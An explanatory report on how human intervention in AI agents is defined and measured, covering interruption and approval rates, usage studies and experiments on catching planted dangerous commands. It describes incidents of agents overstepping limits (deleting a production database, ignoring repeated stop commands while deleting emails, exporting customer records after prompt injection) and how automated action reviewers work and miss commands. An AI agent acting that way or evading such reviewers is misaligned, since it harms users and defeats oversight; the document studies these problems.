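# How often AI agents that operate software need human intervention, and how it is measured

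## What counts as an intervention, and how a rate is calculated

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment service. Besides answering a question about flights, as a chatbot would, an agent can open the airline's site, fill in the form and pay if its user has given it a card. Some people approve every action an agent takes, while others hand over a job and come back an hour later. The intervention rate measures this involvement as the number of times people interrupt an agent or take over from it, divided by a stated amount of activity, such as actions or sessions. For self-driving cars, the activity can be miles driven, and California counts "disengagements", in which a test car switches to manual driving.

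An intervention rate is a count of events divided by a number of units. Nearly all the disagreement is about which events to count and which unit to divide by, and published figures differ on both.

### How an agent operates software

A language model only produces text, so another program has to turn some of that text into actions. *How the agent loop works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, describes how the program behind the company's coding agent, Claude Code, does this. The model receives the user's instruction and a list of available tools, then replies with text, a request to use a tool, or both. The program runs any requested tool and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

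In the documentation's example, an agent is told to fix some failing tests. It runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one, reruns the tests and reports that they pass. Each action through a tool is a tool call, so this job took five, counting the two file reads separately. A browser agent works the same way, except that it reads web pages. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied a browser agent that receives a screenshot and a structured listing of the page before every step.

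People can control whether the program executes a request from the model. Depending on the settings, the program executes the request immediately, refuses it, or holds it until the user decides. The program returns any refusal to the model as it would a result, and the model typically tries another approach.

### Four ways to supervise an agent

The most direct way for a user to intervene is to approve each action. A permission prompt is a request for the user to approve a specific action before it runs, and the approval rate is the share of these prompts that users accept. The program's rules trigger the prompt, regardless of the model's uncertainty, and these rules vary a good deal between products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the public documentation of 30 agents, describes command-line agents that require approval before editing files or running commands, and browser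 agents that require it only before risky steps such as logging in or paying.

Some products also ask the user to approve a whole plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists this "plan preview" separately from the confirmation of single steps, and the two should also be counted separately. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one command. For example, a user who approves the plan "Pay the rent" cannot tell whether the agent will type the wrong account number.

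People also intervene by answering the agent's questions. In an agent-initiated stop, the agent chooses to pause to ask something or to have an action confirmed. This can look just like a permission prompt on the screen, but the number of agent-initiated stops reflects how the model behaves when a task is unclear, while the number of permission prompts depends mostly on the settings.

An interruption is a user stopping the agent while it works, without having been asked. A takeover is a person carrying out steps in the agent's place. Either the person or the agent can start a takeover; for example, an agent stuck on a login page may ask for help. Only interruptions and takeovers count as interventions here; approving a prompt or answering a question does not.

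Finally, the user can review the result afterwards. This appears in the log only if the user then asks for a correction, and it is difficult to do well. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve employees of a large technology firm an agent called Magentic-UI, which lets users edit its plan, take over its browser, approve irreversible actions and read a summary at the end. One task was to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer.

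Many products now use an automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks each action in place of a permission prompt. A block by this model should not count as a human intervention because no person is involved, though it may lead the agent to stop and ask a person.

### One log, several rates

Suppose a shop owner has an agent move her price list from a spreadsheet to the shop's website. The session takes 60 tool calls over 5 turns, where a turn runs from a user's instruction until the agent stops for any reason. Twelve of the calls trigger permission prompts, and she approves them all. Three turns end because the agent has finished. One ends when the agent asks whether the prices include tax, and another ends when she sees that the agent is about to overwrite last year's page and presses stop.

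| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts per tool call | 12 / 60 | 20% |
| Approval rate | 12 / 12 | 100% |
| Agent-initiated stops per turn | 1 / 5 | 20% |
| Interruptions per turn | 1 / 5 | 20% |
| Interruptions per tool call | 1 / 60 | 1.7% |
| Sessions with at least one interruption | 1 / 1 | 100% |

There were no takeovers, so the intervention rate equals the interruption rate. It can correctly be reported as 1.7%, 20% or 100%, depending on how it is calculated, and an advertiser would probably choose the lowest figure.

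Each unit has a weakness. Tool calls are plentiful and easy to count, but reading a file and deleting a database each count as one call, and an agent can lower its interruption rate by taking unnecessary steps. If the shopkeeper's agent had wasted another 60 calls on rereading files, its rate per tool call would have halved. Turns are closer to what a user experiences, but they get longer as people assign bigger jobs, which raises the rate per turn even if the agent is no worse. The share of sessions with at least one interruption depends heavily on session length. If every call had a 1-in-60 chance of being interrupted, 15% of 10-call sessions would contain an interruption, compared with 64% of 60-call sessions and 97% of 200-call sessions.

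The word "turn" can also mislead, because Anthropic uses it in two senses. In its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic's interruption rates for Claude Code, roughly 5% to 9% per turn, use this meaning. In its developer documentation, a turn is one round trip between the model and its tools. Fixing the failing tests is one turn by the study's definition and four by the documentation's. If the shopkeeper's 60 calls took 40 round trips, her one interruption would come to 2.5% per round trip.

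The numerator causes similar confusion. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent, reports that its automated reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it examines, and that about 7% of chats that use this reviewer lead to at least one interruption. Here "interruption" means that the software interrupts the user, the reverse of the meaning above. The two percentages also aren't comparable, because the 7% is a share of chats, most actions never reach the reviewer, and the agent often finds another route after a block without interrupting the user.

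With takeovers there is the further question of whether to count occasions or steps. Guo and colleagues define an intervention event as an unbroken run of steps in which the person is in control. Their "frequency" divides the number of these events by all steps, human and agent. Their "intensity" divides human steps by agent steps. A user who steps in once and makes ten clicks therefore scores low on frequency and high on intensity. And the paper is not quite consistent about intensity: a caption describes it as the percentage of human actions, which would put all steps underneath. On the ten standard tasks, people took 1.6 steps on average and the agent 7.1, which gives 23% by the formula and 18% by the caption. (The published value is 21.63%, nearer the formula.)

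### Involvement, catching and harm

All the rates in the table measure how often a person is involved in any way. Safety depends on two other quantities that can't be calculated from the log, though people often read these rates as evidence about safety. The first is the catch rate, which is the share of harmful or mistaken actions that a reviewer stops. Calculating it requires knowing about all the mistakes, including those nobody noticed at the time. The second is the harm from actions that reviewers don't stop, which depends on how severe those actions are as well as how many there are.

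To measure these for the shopkeeper, suppose a colleague reviews all 60 calls the next day and finds three mistakes. The agent tried to overwrite last year's page, and she stopped it without being prompted. It deleted the only backup of the spreadsheet after she approved the deletion at one of the twelve prompts. It also rounded forty prices wrongly in a call that triggered no prompt. Her catch rate is one in three overall, and zero out of one for mistakes that triggered a prompt. The harm she didn't prevent is a lost backup and forty wrong prices.

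These quantities can change independently. If she switched the prompts off, she would be involved much less but catch just as many mistakes, because the prompts were catching none. If a better model no longer tried to overwrite the old page but still made the two subtler mistakes, her catch rate would drop from a third to zero, even though the agent had improved and the harm was the same.

Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands deliberately shown to them. It also reports that 6.3% of a set of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. These figures should not be multiplied together, because the 6.3% comes only from sessions that a safety system had already flagged and is not the chance of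 serious harm in an ordinary session.

Another approach is to fix the outcome and measure how much human involvement it takes to reach it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports such a comparison from a study called READY. Two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy without help, but to reach the same 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. Presumably the second was better at sending people the cases it would have got wrong.

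### What a low rate can mean

Suppose another shop uses an agent for a month and nobody interrupts it. The favourable explanation is that the agent worked well and did nothing that needed stopping.

A low intervention rate can also mean that users weren't checking the agent's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. It also argues that long use of automation gradually weakens the skills and awareness a supervisor needs, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. This position paper relies partly on evidence from other kinds of automation and on users' own reports, so it doesn't establish how many agent users are affected. However common the problem is, a log can look the same whether the agent made no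 mistakes or the user missed them.

Easy work also lowers the rate, and it can reverse a comparison between two agents. Suppose users interrupt agent A in 2% of easy turns and 20% of hard ones, and agent B in 3% and 25%. If more interruptions mean more mistakes, B is worse at both. But if half of A's turns are hard and only 5% of B's are, A's overall rate is 11% and B's is about 4%. Reporting the rate separately for each level of difficulty avoids this problem, but requires someone to have graded the tasks.

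Some products give the user no good way to step in. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats the supervisor's ability to act and the availability of a workable intervention as separate conditions, and a skilled, alert supervisor may still lack the second. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of its 30 agents. Four agents that run on their own had none, and some business platforms could only stop every agent at once, which most people would hesitate to do over one doubtful email. The index is based on documentation, not tests, so some agents may have undocumented stop controls. If users have no way to interrupt an agent, its interruption rate is necessarily zero.

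A high intervention rate is also ambiguous, because an intervention can correct the user's instruction as much as the agent. Participants in Guo and colleagues' study often didn't mention a preference, such as which brand of toothpaste they wanted, until they saw the agent choosing against it.

### Missed chances and failed stops

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly documented incidents into twelve kinds of failure. While doing so, they separated incidents in which nobody had a chance to intervene from those in which someone tried and failed, because what the user could have done differed between the two.

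They classify a failure as "no timely intervention" when it is visible but leaves no meaningful opportunity to stop the action before it takes effect. They found 60 such failures. In one, a coding agent deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with its volume-level backups, in roughly nine seconds. In another, someone induced a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records, and the export required no approval.

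"Intervention or handoff failure" covers 42 incidents in which someone recognised the problem and tried to stop the agent or pass control to a person, but failed. An alignment director at Meta watched an agent built on the open-source OpenClaw software delete emails from her inbox. She sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but the agent continued. It had permanently deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the process.

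The PocketOS deletion adds nothing to the count of interventions, because nobody had time to act, while the inbox deletion adds several, none of which worked. So a product with a broken stop button may have a higher intervention rate than one that acts too fast for anyone to press it. Reviewers could distinguish the two problems using a log that records when the user tried to stop the agent, when the agent stopped, and which calls ran in between. A checkpoint or a delay before the action helps when users would otherwise have no time to intervene, but a failed stop calls for a control that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Wang and colleagues observe that users who regained control generally did so from outside the interaction, for example from a second device.

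The totals of 60 and 42 do not show which failure is more common in use, because they cover only incidents that reached the public record, and one incident can fall under several headings. The 42 also include many cases of chatbots persisting after a user objected, which is quite different from an agent operating software.

### How much a few events can show

The shopkeeper interrupted one turn in five. That is 20%, but nobody should expect 20 interruptions in her next hundred turns. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson score interval, which Anthropic also uses for its interruption rates. For k events in n trials, with p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

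(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

One interruption in 5 turns gives a range of 3.6% to 62%, and one in 60 tool calls gives 0.3% to 8.9%. A single interruption is therefore consistent with an agent that users hardly ever need to stop or one they need to stop more often than not.

If no events occur in n independent trials, the highest plausible probability of an event per trial, at the 95% level, is about 3/n. To see why, suppose an event has probability p on each trial. The chance of seeing none in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ, and the largest plausible p makes this chance 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

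By this rule, 300 tool calls without a harmful action give an upper bound of 1% per call. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 such calls. The shopkeeper refused none of her 12 prompts, so the upper bound on her refusal rate is 3/12, or 25% (the exact figure is 22%, since the approximation is rough for small n). She might refuse one prompt in five on average and have happened to see 12 harmless ones.

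The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that trials are independent. Sixty calls from one session share one user, one task and one model, and a person who has stopped reading the prompts will probably approve the next one as well. A thousand approvals by one person mostly show how that person behaves, so the safer n for claims about users in general is the number of people.

The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every event. If they notice only a fraction c of harmful actions, the chance of noticing none in n calls becomes (1 − cp)ⁿ, and the upper bound rises to about 3/(cn). For a reviewer like the shopkeeper, who spotted one mistake in three, 300 calls with no harmful action noticed give an upper bound of about 3%.

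## Usage data: how often people approve, interrupt and correct working agents

A company that runs an agent for the public can count millions of turns, so chance affects its figures far less than it affects the shopkeeper's. It is harder to know what the counted events mean. The largest published analysis, Anthropic's study of February 2026, uses two sources. One is Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, where it can link the requests in a session and follow a job from start to finish. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build agents on its models. The API calls come from thousands of customers doing many kinds of work, but Anthropic can't reliably link them into sessions and had to judge each one in isolation. Only the Claude Code data can therefore show a user interrupting an agent.

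Outsiders can't inspect those logs, but they can inspect a smaller public dataset, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). It contains almost 18,000 coding sessions, with about 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. The sessions come from open-source developers who installed a logging tool and published the logs along with their code. These volunteers are probably not typical users.

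### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

During Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

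People can trust an agent more and also stop it more often, partly because the same objection is counted differently depending on whether they approve each action. Suppose the agent is about to edit the wrong file. A user who approves every action can refuse at the prompt, which is logged as a refusal. A user who has switched the prompts off must press stop, which is logged as an interruption.

A rough calculation suggests that greater use of auto-approval isn't the whole explanation. Let m be the share of turns that users interrupt in manually approved sessions and a the share in auto-approved ones. Suppose neither share changes with experience and both kinds of session have the same number of turns. Then 0.8m + 0.2a = 5% for new users and 0.6m + 0.4a = 9% for experienced ones, which gives m = 1% and a = 21%. Users would have to interrupt auto-approved turns about twenty times as often as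 manually approved ones. That gap is possible but very large, so experienced users probably differ in other ways too.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. They may also be better at noticing when to step in. They are also an unusual group, because the analysis covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. People who tried the product and gave up contribute only to the beginning of the curve.

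Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, and argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action. The data support the claim that some experienced users still watch their agents, but don't establish that these users stop the right actions.

### Why people stop agents, and why agents stop

Anthropic had its model Claude sort the reasons behind 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common reasons on each side.

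| Why users interrupted | Share | Why the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
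| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

Few of these interruptions seem intended to prevent an accident. The largest group, 32% of the total, combines corrections of the agent with information the user left out. The next four groups, together 36%, involve the agent being slow or doing too much, users wanting to carry on by themselves, and changes of plan. The remaining 32% fall outside the listed categories.

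The agent's own stops are also mostly for practical reasons, and only about one in nine is to ask for approval or confirmation. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

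Baumann and colleagues found the opposite in their Claude Code sessions, where users interrupted 4.5% of turns and the agent asked for clarification in about 3%. They were surprised by how rarely the agent asked. The two studies cover different users and months, and may have defined "clarification" differently. It's not yet settled whether agents ask more often than people interrupt. In both studies, users interrupted only a small minority of turns.

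### Corrections after the agent has finished

Most objections come after the agent stops. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to check the user prompt after each turn for corrections, rejections and reports of failure, which they call "pushback". They found pushback after 45.7% of turns. Users interrupted another 4.5%, bringing the total to 50.2%, so counting only interruptions would miss about ten in eleven objections.

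Pushback is a much looser category than interruption. A developer who asks for a larger heading may be correcting a mistake, or may have formed the preference only after seeing the page. The researchers tested the labelling model against human labels, and people agreed with each other moderately to highly, but a borderline remark can still be labelled either way. A pushback rate of 46% is also compatible with most sessions succeeding in the end, and the labelling model gave 87.5% of sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100.

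Users also correct agents without telling them. Only 59.4% of the code the agents produced survived into the users' saved changes, and users chose not to keep most of the rest. Deleting an agent's code without comment overrules the agent as much as complaining does, but it isn't counted as an interruption or pushback.

The same dataset allows a check on whether these rates track safety. Baumann and colleagues separated sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code, often called "vibe coding", from those in which people wrote some or all of it. Users interrupted and pushed back at similar rates in each group, but an automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the vibe-coded changes, compared with 0.15 where people and agents shared the writing and 0.12 where people wrote everything. The projects may have differed in other ways, and a scanner's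 warning isn't a confirmed vulnerability. Still, there was little sign of this difference in the rates of interruption and pushback.

### Longer turns and harder jobs

Most turns are too short for much supervision. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds in Anthropic's study and about 20 seconds in the study by Baumann and colleagues. A user who looks away briefly may miss the whole turn, which helps keep the interruption rate down.

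The longest turns have changed more. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat, as the number of users doubled and people perhaps returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks. In the SWE-chat data, the 99.9th percentile is 55 minutes. Anthropic notes that the growth was smooth across model releases, and infers that users' trust and ambition contributed as well as the models' abilities. Turn length is a crude measure of both, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner and so appears less autonomous.

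The most encouraging figures come from Anthropic's staff. From August to December 2025, their average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. Together, these changes are better evidence that the agent needed less help than a fall in interventions alone, because users who had stopped paying attention would not usually get better results. But Claude rated both difficulty and success, and the doubling covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figures are averages over sessions. Anthropic's staff also know the product unusually well, so the results may not hold for other users.

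OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives a comparable figure for the company's own research organisation. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours. The agent may have finished much sooner. A classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out the uncertain ones.

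OpenAI counts whole tasks and Anthropic counts turns, so OpenAI's "over half" can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 5% to 9%. If users interrupt each turn with a probability of 5%, independently, a task of 14 turns has a 51% chance of at least one interruption. At 9%, the chance passes 50% at eight turns. The figures could therefore describe much the same behaviour. They could also describe considerably different behaviour, since OpenAI describes its interventions as "human steering", which may include guidance that Anthropic would not count as an interruption.

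The figure covers only successes, so it is hard to interpret as a measure of oversight. It shows that people contributed to many successes, but not how many failures they tried to fix, or how many of the successes without human help would have passed a careful check.

OpenAI's researchers also have less time to watch each agent. By mid-August 2026, the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Each hour of agent work would have received about 19 minutes of human attention if staff had done nothing but supervise, and they also have other work to do.

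### Human involvement in API calls

Claude Code is a single product, used overwhelmingly for programming. The API sample is broader, though software engineering still accounts for nearly half of it. Anthropic had Claude examine each call with the surrounding instructions and conversation, and estimated that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

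People were less involved in more complex tasks. Claude found some form of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more independence.

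Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because of the mistakes it found when it checked Claude's labels by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. This can happen when, for example, an agent moderating a forum reads messages from people who aren't supervising it.

Missing context can instead make human involvement look lower than it is. A customer's employees may review the agent's output in another program that Anthropic can't see, so a call that seems unsupervised may not be. The 73% is therefore an upper bound only on the human involvement visible in the transcripts. Anthropic also couldn't always tell whether an action was real. In one group of calls, agents appeared to trade cryptocurrency for profit with high autonomy, but Anthropic doesn't know whether the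 trades took place. It believes that many of the calls that appeared to steal data were tests.

Sampling by tool call also gives long jobs more weight. A coding job with 200 calls carries as much weight as a hundred two-call jobs combined. The 73% is therefore not the share of agents that have a person supervising them, or the share of jobs in which somebody helped. A few very long coding jobs could change the percentage considerably while most agents stayed the same.

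The 0.8% of calls that were irreversible amount to about 8,000 actions in a sample of this size. If every call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 38% of 60-call sessions would include at least one. But irreversible actions surely cluster in certain jobs. An agent that answers customers might send emails all day, while one that summarises files sends none, so the average across all calls is a poor guide to either.

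### Approval rates before and after the prompts go

Published approval rates have always been very high. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic was reporting 97%.

Anthropic argues that such a high approval rate suggests many people approve requests without reading them, though careful users would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. The company's experiment with paid testers is stronger evidence that people approve without reading.

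Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. They probably read plans more carefully, because a plan describes the whole job in ordinary language, usually at a natural pause, whereas a permission prompt may show one obscure command in the middle of something else. But they also have more reasons to reject a plan. They may dislike the order of the steps or remember an extra requirement, while a routine command to list the files in a folder gives them little to object to. The gap therefore probably reflects differences in both attention and what users are judging.

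The approval rate also leaves out people who have turned off prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses the permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some of these commands in advance. Many of these rules allow anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is close to allowing everything because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere.

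OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had allowed every command beginning with "python". A user who does this may approve one prompt and never see another like it, so the approval rate counts that one approval but none of the actions that follow.

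Companies themselves are now removing most of the approval prompts. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in "auto mode", in which an automated reviewer, rather than the user, checks actions. People who had chosen another default kept it. Enterprise customers and those using the API or other companies' cloud services still had to opt in. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the three plans the following week, and that enterprise administrators would receive an email before their organisations switched.

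According to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode by default from version 2.1.283 onwards. The page doesn't limit this default to particular plans. Users and administrators can still choose manual approval, and some people run older versions, so we can't tell from the default what share of sessions uses auto mode.

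Once the prompts are off by default, the approval rate covers a different set of actions, so it can change even if users are as careful as before. Suppose users see 1,000 prompts and refuse 30, which gives an approval rate of 97%. An automated reviewer then handles 900 of the routine actions they would have approved. If users treat the other 100 as before, they still refuse 30, and the approval rate falls to 70%. If the reviewer also blocks those 30 before anyone sees them, users approve all 70 that remain, and the rate is 100%.

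Users still see some prompts in auto mode. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and users can write rules that require a prompt for particular tools. But an approval rate based on these remaining prompts can't be compared with the earlier 97%. The interruption rate is also hard to compare, because Anthropic measured its 5% to 9% while manual approval was the default, and people who can no longer object at a prompt may press stop more often.

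Product announcements can blur the distinction between an agent pausing for permission and a user stopping it. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, because sessions pause less often. If permission prompts count as interruptions, removing them would by itself produce much of this gain, even if users pressed stop as often as before.

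Vorwerck's interviews with customers suggest that some people now focus their attention on actions where a mistake could do serious harm. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving car company, runs three or four sessions at once in auto mode, but checks each code review by hand before the agent sends it to a colleague. A cloud engineer at Gusto, a business software company, verifies every tool call when an agent is working on live systems. The interviews appear on the vendor's own blog, so they probably overrepresent satisfied customers. Still, this is a sensible way to supervise, and an average over all tool calls would make it look like neglect.

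Other developers have mostly published figures on how often their software stops to ask for approval. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex sessions with an automated reviewer stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. In their illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions run inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without approval. With manual approval, the user would be prompted for each of the other 720. The automated reviewer instead approves 713 and refuses 7. After those refusals, the agent finds a safer alternative in 4 cases and asks the user in 3. By April 2026, automated review accounted for most of the text that OpenAI's staff processed with the Codex desktop app.

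Cursor already makes an automated reviewer the default for new users (Gomes and McPeak, *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*). The company's interruption figure also describes stops by the software. No developer except Anthropic appears to have published how often its customers stop a working agent without being asked, and there seem to be no comparable figures for agents that browse, shop or handle office work.

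### Code that nobody else reviews

In programming, people have one more chance to intervene before the work takes effect. Developers usually submit a change as a "pull request", which colleagues can inspect before someone merges it into the shared code. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 merged pull requests from 7 May to 5 June 2026, all written by agents in public projects. Each project either belonged to an organisation or had at least ten "stars", GitHub's form of bookmark. For 44.3% of the pull requests, nobody other than the author had reviewed the change on GitHub, not counting automated accounts.

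| Agent | Merged changes with a human reviewer | Median time to merge |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 87.5% | 4.3 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 78.3% | 43 minutes |
| Devin | 41.7% | 17 minutes |
| OpenAI Codex | 38.7% | 11 minutes |
| Jules | 37.5% | 1.2 hours |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 25 minutes |

Someone may still have read the code in a change listed as "No reviewer". A developer working alone might check every line in an editor and then merge the change without leaving a review on GitHub. The developer can count as the reviewer if the agent submits changes from its own account, but not if it uses the developer's account, because the developer then counts as the author. This may explain some of the gap between agents, so the table isn't a reliable ranking of how careful their users are.

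The sample is also small. If the 230 changes are treated as independent, the Wilson interval for the unreviewed share runs from 38% to 51%. The intervals for individual agents are much wider, because each agent has an average of only 38 changes. The sample excludes private projects, where employers may require a second person's approval. For the reviewed changes, GitHub records that a person submitted a review but not how closely they read the code.

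## Experiments: whether people catch the mistake when they are asked

A log can show that someone approved a command, but not whether they would have refused a dangerous one. To find out, an experimenter can plant mistakes and see who stops them. The experimenter knows where every planted mistake is, so the catch rate is easy to calculate.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic reported the largest experiment of this kind when it announced that auto mode was becoming the default in Claude Code. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, in which they answered permission prompts while working in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew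 they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

They refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers refused 6 that it had allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
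|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the reviewer stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the 89.0% that the reviewer stopped alone. If the testers had caught the 116 commands that the reviewer missed at the same rate as dangerous commands in general, they would have refused about 16 of them. They refused only 6, so those commands seem to have been harder for people to catch too. This suggests that a person who has to approve every command adds little protection beyond the reviewer, though someone who saw only a few doubtful commands might do better.

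Each tester faced one dangerous command, so the results don't depend on repeated answers from a few people. The Wilson interval for the testers' catch rate runs from 11.6% to 15.8%, so chance isn't a serious problem.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The reviewer's catch rate stayed flat. Real Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all permission prompts, nearly all of which are presumably harmless. If the testers refused harmless commands equally often, they could barely tell dangerous commands from harmless ones by the end of a long session. This is only a guess, because Anthropic hasn't published the testers' refusal rate for harmless commands.

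The decline may have a second cause. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If the swap happened after a certain time rather than a certain number of prompts, the people who had already answered 50 prompts would mostly be fast clickers, who probably read less carefully from the start. The announcement doesn't explain how the researchers chose when to make the swap.

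### Would developers do better on their own projects?

The testers had nothing of their own to lose. A developer who might delete her own database has more reason to read a command, and is more likely to notice that it names the live database, not the test copy. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. The 13.6% could therefore be too low or too high for ordinary work.

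The researchers picked clearly dangerous commands, while many real mistakes involve a harmless-looking command run in the wrong folder. The announcement also doesn't give the number of different commands. If there were only 20 and the reviewer always allowed the same two, its miss rate would be about 10% no matter how many testers took part. The 89% would then be much less certain than a sample of 1,053 suggests.

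Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead and published the result in a product announcement. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. The day after the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison agreed on his blog that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the reviewer still missed 11% of the commands.

Even so, to match the reviewer, developers working on their own projects would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. The reviewer is probably better than a typical user clicking through prompts at catching commands that are obviously dangerous from their text. The comparison is weaker evidence about subtler mistakes, or about someone who reads every command carefully.

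### How the automated reviewer decides

According to Anthropic's March account of the design, auto mode immediately runs actions that only read or search files and actions that the user has specifically allowed. It also runs edits to files inside the project folder without review, because developers can usually undo them with version control. Most other actions go to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Auto mode also suspends very broad permissions, such as a rule allowing anything run through Python.

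The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to talk it into a bad decision. It also doesn't see the results the tools return, which protects it from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI system in a web page or file. But this means the reviewer sometimes lacks useful facts. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

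In OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, the reviewer receives tool results and the agent's visible updates, and can run read-only checks to fill in missing context, according to OpenAI's developer documentation.

Anthropic's reviewer works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If it says to block, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning through it before deciding. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of the tool calls in ordinary staff use, and adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also let through some dangerous actions that the first would have blocked, which raised the miss rate on a set of real mistakes from 6.6% to 17%.

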